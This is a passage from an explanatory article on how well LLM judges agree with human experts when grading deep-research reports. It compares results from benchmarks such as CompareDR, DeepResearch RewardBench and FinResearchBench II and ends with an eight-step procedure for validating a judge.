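RACE agrees with the experts slightly more often than they agree with one another, but this doesn't make it better than an expert. The published formula compares RACE with the average of three experts, which is steadier than one person's opinion, while the 68.44% figure for agreement between experts presumably compares individuals.

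Removing the reference report from RACE lowered its agreement with human experts by almost 5 points, and using the same criteria for every task lowered it by 3. Removing the weights changed agreement by only 0.22 points, less than one pair in 300.

How much a reference helps may depend on the judge. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, adding a reference to written criteria didn't help the judges on average, even on reports from the same benchmark.

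Du and colleagues also checked the model that grades citations for FACT. On 100 claim-page pairs, it agreed with people on 96% of the citations they considered supported and 92% of those they considered unsupported. It is evidently easier to agree on whether a page supports a claim than on which of two long reports is better.

### CompareDR: a complex method against a simple question

CompareDR, from November 2026, tests whether a more elaborate judge agrees better with people. Wu and colleagues took 40 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, from three benchmarks and wrote 1,099 criteria for them. Three reviewers independently checked the draft criteria and agreed in 93% of cases on whether to keep, revise or remove them.

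The test of agreement used two pairs of reports per task, 80 in all, with small, medium and large gaps between their automatic scores. A reviewer read each pair without knowing which agents had written the reports or how the judge had scored them. The reviewer then chose the better report or declared a tie, overall and on each of five dimensions.

| Method | Pairs matched | Agreement | 95% interval | Judge model |
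|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of pointwise and pairwise grading | 69 of 80 | 86.25% | 77.5–93.75% | GPT-5.5 |
| Direct question: which report is better? | 67 of 80 | 83.75% | 76.25–91.25% | GPT-5.5 |
| OpenRS, which writes new criteria for each pair | 63 of 80 | 78.75% | 68.75–87.5% | GPT-5.5 |
| The source benchmarks' own protocols | 51 of 80 | 63.75% | 52.5–73.75% | Varies |

The hybrid method beat the direct question by only two pairs. The interval for the difference runs from −3.75 to +8.75 points, so the study doesn't show that the hybrid is better at predicting an overall preference. Its advantage is the detail it gives about each report's strengths and weaknesses. Someone who only wants a winner could ask the direct question and use much less computing.

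Because the judge models differ, it is unclear how much of the 20-point gap for the source protocols comes from the protocols themselves. The ResearchRubrics protocol, for example, ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a newer model's judgments might have matched the reviewer's more often.

All the figures depend on one reviewer from the project team. Nobody else judged the 80 pairs, so there is no measure of how often a second person would have agreed.

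The hybrid also missed all seven ties. In the other four disagreements, it chose the report that the experts did not. A judge that never declares a tie will exaggerate small differences, which matters when the leading agents are as close as those in CompareDR.

Agreement was lower on individual dimensions than overall:

| Dimension | Agreement with the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | 78.75% |
| Synthesis | 72.50% |
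| Readability | 67.50% |
| Responsiveness | 65.00% |
| Evidence | 58.75% |

The judge and the reviewer agreed more on reasoning than on evidence. A possible reason is that the judge could request checks of important claims, while the reviewer may have relied more on how well supported the report seemed.

### Can a judge tell when a report gets worse?

A reviewer's preference is partly a matter of taste. The deliberate revisions by Wu and colleagues provide cases with a known answer. For each task, a language model turned one report into an improved version, a worse version and an equally good version. The table shows how often each method recognised the change:

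| Method | Better | Worse | Equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 80% | 48% | 67% |
| Pointwise scoring with the same coverage | 15% | 35% | 74% |
| RACE | 30% | 50% | 44% |
| Source benchmarks' protocols | 53% | 40% | 15% |

The hybrid was by far the best at recognising improvements, but no method detected more than half of the changes for the worse. A developer relying on one of these scores could easily release a new version of an agent without noticing that its reports had become worse.

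The figures are also somewhat inflated. Each method needs a threshold for how large a change in score counts as a real difference, and the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on these same revisions. They didn't include the direct question in this comparison, although it came closest to the hybrid in the test of preferences.

The gain varied by dimension. When a revision targeted evidence, the hybrid was right in 8 of 18 cases and pointwise scoring in 9. The revisions mostly left the facts unchanged, so they barely tested whether either method would detect a false claim.

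### General researchers and specialists

The choice of experts also affects the result. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* using ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions from real users. Its judge scores how much of the expected content a report covers, how much of the report is relevant, and how well the citations support the claims.

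Five experts took part, in three different settings:

| Setting | Questions | Pairs | What the experts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 200 | 600 | Ranked three reports by overall preference |
| Questions near their own field | 20 | 60 | Rated each criterion, then ranked the reports |
| Questions they wrote on subjects they knew intimately | 25 | 75 | Rated each criterion, then ranked the reports |

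On the random questions, two experts agreed on only 55.0% of pairs, and the judge agreed with the experts on 51.6%. Much of the disagreement involved ties. If cases where one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner earn half credit, agreement between experts rises to 82.9%. Agreement percentages are therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers explain how they counted ties.

Agreement also depends on which agents are compared. The correlation of system averages rose from 0.40 to 0.70 when Hwang and colleagues left out one product, Elicit. Agreement was also higher when they compared three agents of clearly different quality, because the choices were easier. CompareDR's 86% and DeepResearch Bench's 71% come from different agents and different rules for ties, so they don't show which judge is better.

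The LLM judge matched the experts' overall preferences on 65.0% of pairs when the subject was close to the experts' field, but on only 57.3% when they specialized in that exact subject. Hwang and colleagues conclude that a model can stand in for a general researcher but not yet for a specialist. This is plausible, since a specialist in battery wear would expect more from the bus report than a general transport planner would.

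The evidence is fairly weak, though, because a gap of 7.7 points between samples of 60 and 75 pairs could easily be chance. The questions also differed, a fifth expert joined the specialist setting, and another product replaced Elicit. On relevance, the pattern reversed, with the judge agreeing more with the specialists (54.7%) than with the general researchers (43.3%).

In a follow-up, experts saw the judge's reasons for the relevance verdicts they had disagreed with. The general researchers changed their minds more often than the specialists, who tended to treat the difference as a matter of opinion. Showing experts the judge's reasoning before they decide could therefore raise agreement without making the judge any better.

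### Test each criterion separately

Overall preferences are a poor test of a judge's scores on a single criterion. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, the judge's coverage scores matched the general researchers' overall preferences on 25.0% of pairs. When the same researchers rated coverage itself, agreement rose to 58.3%. The lower figure mostly reflects that they preferred reports for reasons other than coverage.

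Even on the same criterion, people and judges need to assess the same text for their scores to be comparable. The experts and the judge initially chose different claims when they checked citations. Once they assessed the same claims, they agreed 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim and 75% of the time on whether a citation was relevant to it. The judge was usually more lenient.

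Some criteria are much more reliable than others. *MetaSyn* (2026), a benchmark for articles that pool the results of many studies, measures how closely people agree with each other and with its automatic grader. On the direction of an article's conclusion, agreement was 93.5% between people and 91.2% between people and the grader. On the rules for which studies to include, it was about 76% between people and 61.3% with the grader. The researchers use the conclusion scores to compare systems closely, but treat the scores for inclusion rules as only descriptive.

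### How well judges do on long reports

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* collected expert judgments on 1,966 texts, from research reports to creative writing, averaging about 9,250 tokens. It tested eight judge configurations, each with and without written criteria and with and without references, for a total of 32 combinations. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference, matched the experts 67.4% of the time. The average was 56.4%, and only 12 combinations exceeded 60%.

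For research reports in their original format, the judges' average agreement with the experts was below the 50% expected from a coin toss, partly because of the counting rules. A judge's refusal to answer counts as a disagreement, and so does giving two reports the same score when the experts preferred one.

Many verdicts also depended on the order of the texts. When GPT-5.2 compared two medical reviews in both orders, it chose the review in the same position both times in 55.6% of cases. Kimi-K2.6 did so in 23.3%.

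*DeepResearch RewardBench* gives a more favourable picture. Its 331 comparisons contain two, three or four reports on the same question, and the judge has to put them in order. The table shows four of the language models it tested:

| Judge | Better of two | Best of four | All four in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9% | 57.6% | 33.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 87.5% | 66.7% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9% | 81.3% | 31.3% |
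| Qwen3-235B | 81.3% | 78.8% | 60.6% |

Accuracy on pairs is high partly because of how the researchers obtained the correct answers. Language models first scored the reports, and three annotators who had PhDs or were studying for them then checked the scores. The benchmark may therefore favor judges that score reports as other models do. GPT-4.1, the best judge of pairs, had also helped to score some of the reports at an early stage.

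The annotators also found the work difficult. They agreed in 63% of cases at first and about 85% after discussion, and the researchers discarded the cases that remained in dispute. Discarding them removes unreliable labels, but also the close calls that a grader faces in practice.

Model judges were 24.8 points less accurate on pairs, on average, when they scored reports one at a time instead of comparing them directly. This was largely because they gave most reports a score of 80 or 85, which produced many ties. The lower accuracy supports pairwise grading when the grader has no detailed criteria.

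Most of these judges are now old, and stronger models seem to agree better with experts. In *InsightPro* (2026), which concerns research ideas rather than reports, GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.59, while the experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57. A much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.43. Both people and models agreed least on whether an idea was sound.

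### When two judges disagree

Comparing two LLM judges is much cheaper than recruiting experts and can reveal scores that depend on the judge. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two judges on ResearcherBench, which has 65 questions about AI research and 931 yes/no criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each graded reports by three agents, giving 5,586 verdicts.

| Agent | Coverage, Claude as judge | Coverage, Gemini as judge |
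|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 69.2% | 81.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 62.0% | 77.1% |
| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 57.9% | 61.8% |

The judges gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time (κ = 0.53). They ranked the agents in the same order, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant only with Claude as the judge. In ResearcherBench's original results, with an older Claude model as judge, OpenAI's agent was slightly ahead.

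OpenAI's score also rose by 15 points when the judge changed, although its reports stayed the same. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable. The two judges disagreed on 27.9% of criteria about critical analysis but on only 14–15% of those that required a list or a detailed account. Rao and Callison-Burch measured agreement only between models here, so their results don't show which judge was right.

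A judge that works well on human writing may also fail on reports by AI, so validation has to use the kind of report the judge will grade. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) tests judges on humanitarian situation reports, half written by professionals and half by language models. One author labelled 100 items without seeing the judges' verdicts. Gemini's agreement with these labels (κ) was 0.86 on the professional reports and 0.73 on the machine-written ones. Luna's fell from 0.76 to 0.47.

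### Keeping only the criteria that judges apply consistently

Instead of accepting disagreement, a benchmark can remove the criteria that cause it. Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FinResearchBench II*, began with 104 questions from users of a financial research service and reports on each from ten products. Language models read the reports and proposed 14,450 yes/no criteria, which then had to pass two filters:

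1. Three LLM judges had to give the same verdict on each of the ten reports. This left 3,687 criteria.
2. At least one report had to pass the criterion and at least one had to fail it. This left 2,600.

Human experts tested the three judges beforehand, on 4,052 verdicts, but didn't choose the criteria. Three financial analysts with about ten years of experience gave their own verdicts on the same items. When the judges were unanimous, the analysts were too in 83.4% of cases. When both groups were unanimous, they gave the same answer 98.7% of the time.

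Requiring judges to be unanimous on a criterion for all ten reports is very strict. In the sample, they were unanimous on about 85% of single verdicts. If verdicts were independent, only 19% of criteria would pass on all ten reports, so a criterion can fail without being especially vague.

Every report passed 1,056 of the 1,087 criteria that the second filter removed. Removing them left the order of the products unchanged but widened the gap between the best and the worst from 26 points to 36. Luan and colleagues also selected criteria using every possible set of seven products, and ranked all ten products each time. These rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the original, so the filter doesn't seem to depend much on which products they tested.

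The filters may still keep criteria that are easy to check and remove ones that matter more. For the bus report, "gives the cost of a depot charger" would probably pass, while "weighs the strongest argument against its recommendation" might not, because judges could reasonably disagree about it. When one model repeated its judgements three times, its verdicts changed on 10.0% of the criteria for insight and 6.9% of those for following instructions. Benchmark developers who use such filters should check how many criteria for analysis remain and have people grade reports on the important ones that were removed.

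The second filter works better for comparing agents than for judging a single report. If every agent gives the price of a bus, a criterion requiring it can't distinguish between them, but a report that omits the price is still inadequate.

### What human preference can't validate

People can choose the report they prefer without noticing that it contains a false claim. Suppose a council receives two equally clear reports on bus services, and one relies on a grant that has closed. A transport expert who doesn't look up the grant may prefer that report because its plan is cheaper. An LLM judge that makes the same choice will agree with the expert, even though both chose the wrong report.

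The time experts spend on each report suggests that this is a real problem, because it leaves little time to open dozens of sources. Du and colleagues say a thorough review of one report typically takes 30 to 60 minutes, but their experts spent about an hour and a half on four reports, or 22 minutes each. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, the experts who gave only an overall ranking spent around 16 minutes per report.

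A result in CompareDR also fits this explanation. When Wu and colleagues removed the fact-check findings from their judge's scoring, its agreement with the reviewer stayed at 69 of 80 pairs. The fact-checks may not have found errors large enough to change the winner. But if the reviewer didn't check the facts either, this test couldn't have shown the value of the fact-checks.

Experts need to check the claims, but their checks are not always enough. In an early trial for *DeepFact*, annotators with PhD-level knowledge worked more slowly and made more mistakes when a report fell just outside their speciality. For example, a specialist in training language models had trouble with a report on retrieval, although both subjects belong to the same field. Some claims would also have taken hours each to check.

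Omissions are even harder to notice, since an expert who doesn't know about a new grant won't see that a report leaves it out. Tests with deliberate errors and outdated reports, like those by Ben Avraham and colleagues, are a better way to check whether a score detects such problems because the researcher already knows what is wrong. High agreement between scores and experts' preferences can't replace these tests.

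### A minimal validation procedure

A team that wants to use an LLM judge can test it in eight steps:

1. Decide what the scores are for. Use the correlation of system averages to validate a ranking of agents, agreement on pairs to validate a choice between reports, and κ to validate yes/no criteria.
2. Choose at least 20 tasks and four reports on each, written by the agents that the judge will grade. This gives 120 pairs and takes three people about 90 hours in total at the pace of Du and colleagues' experts. Include reports of similar quality.
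3. Recruit people who resemble the intended readers, or specialists if the judge has to assess technical details. Have all three judge every report independently, without seeing the agents' names or the judge's verdicts, and allow ties.
4. Have them score each criterion as well as the whole report, with the same instructions as the judge. Don't use a criterion on which they can't agree with one another.
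5. Compare the judge with a simple question to the same model about which report is better. Run both in both orders. If the elaborate method does no better, use it only for the detail it provides.
6. Publish the agreement between people, the treatment of ties and a 95% interval. At 85% agreement, the margin is about 8 points either way with 80 independent pairs and 4 points with 300. Pairs from the same task are not independent, so the real margin is wider.
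7. Test facts separately. Have people open the sources for 100 important claims and search for evidence against them, then add false claims, outdated facts and missing steps to a few reports. Record how many the judge detects and how many sound passages it rejects.
8. Grade everything again with a judge from another company. If the winner changes, report a tie. Repeat the procedure on a smaller sample whenever the judge model or the agents change.
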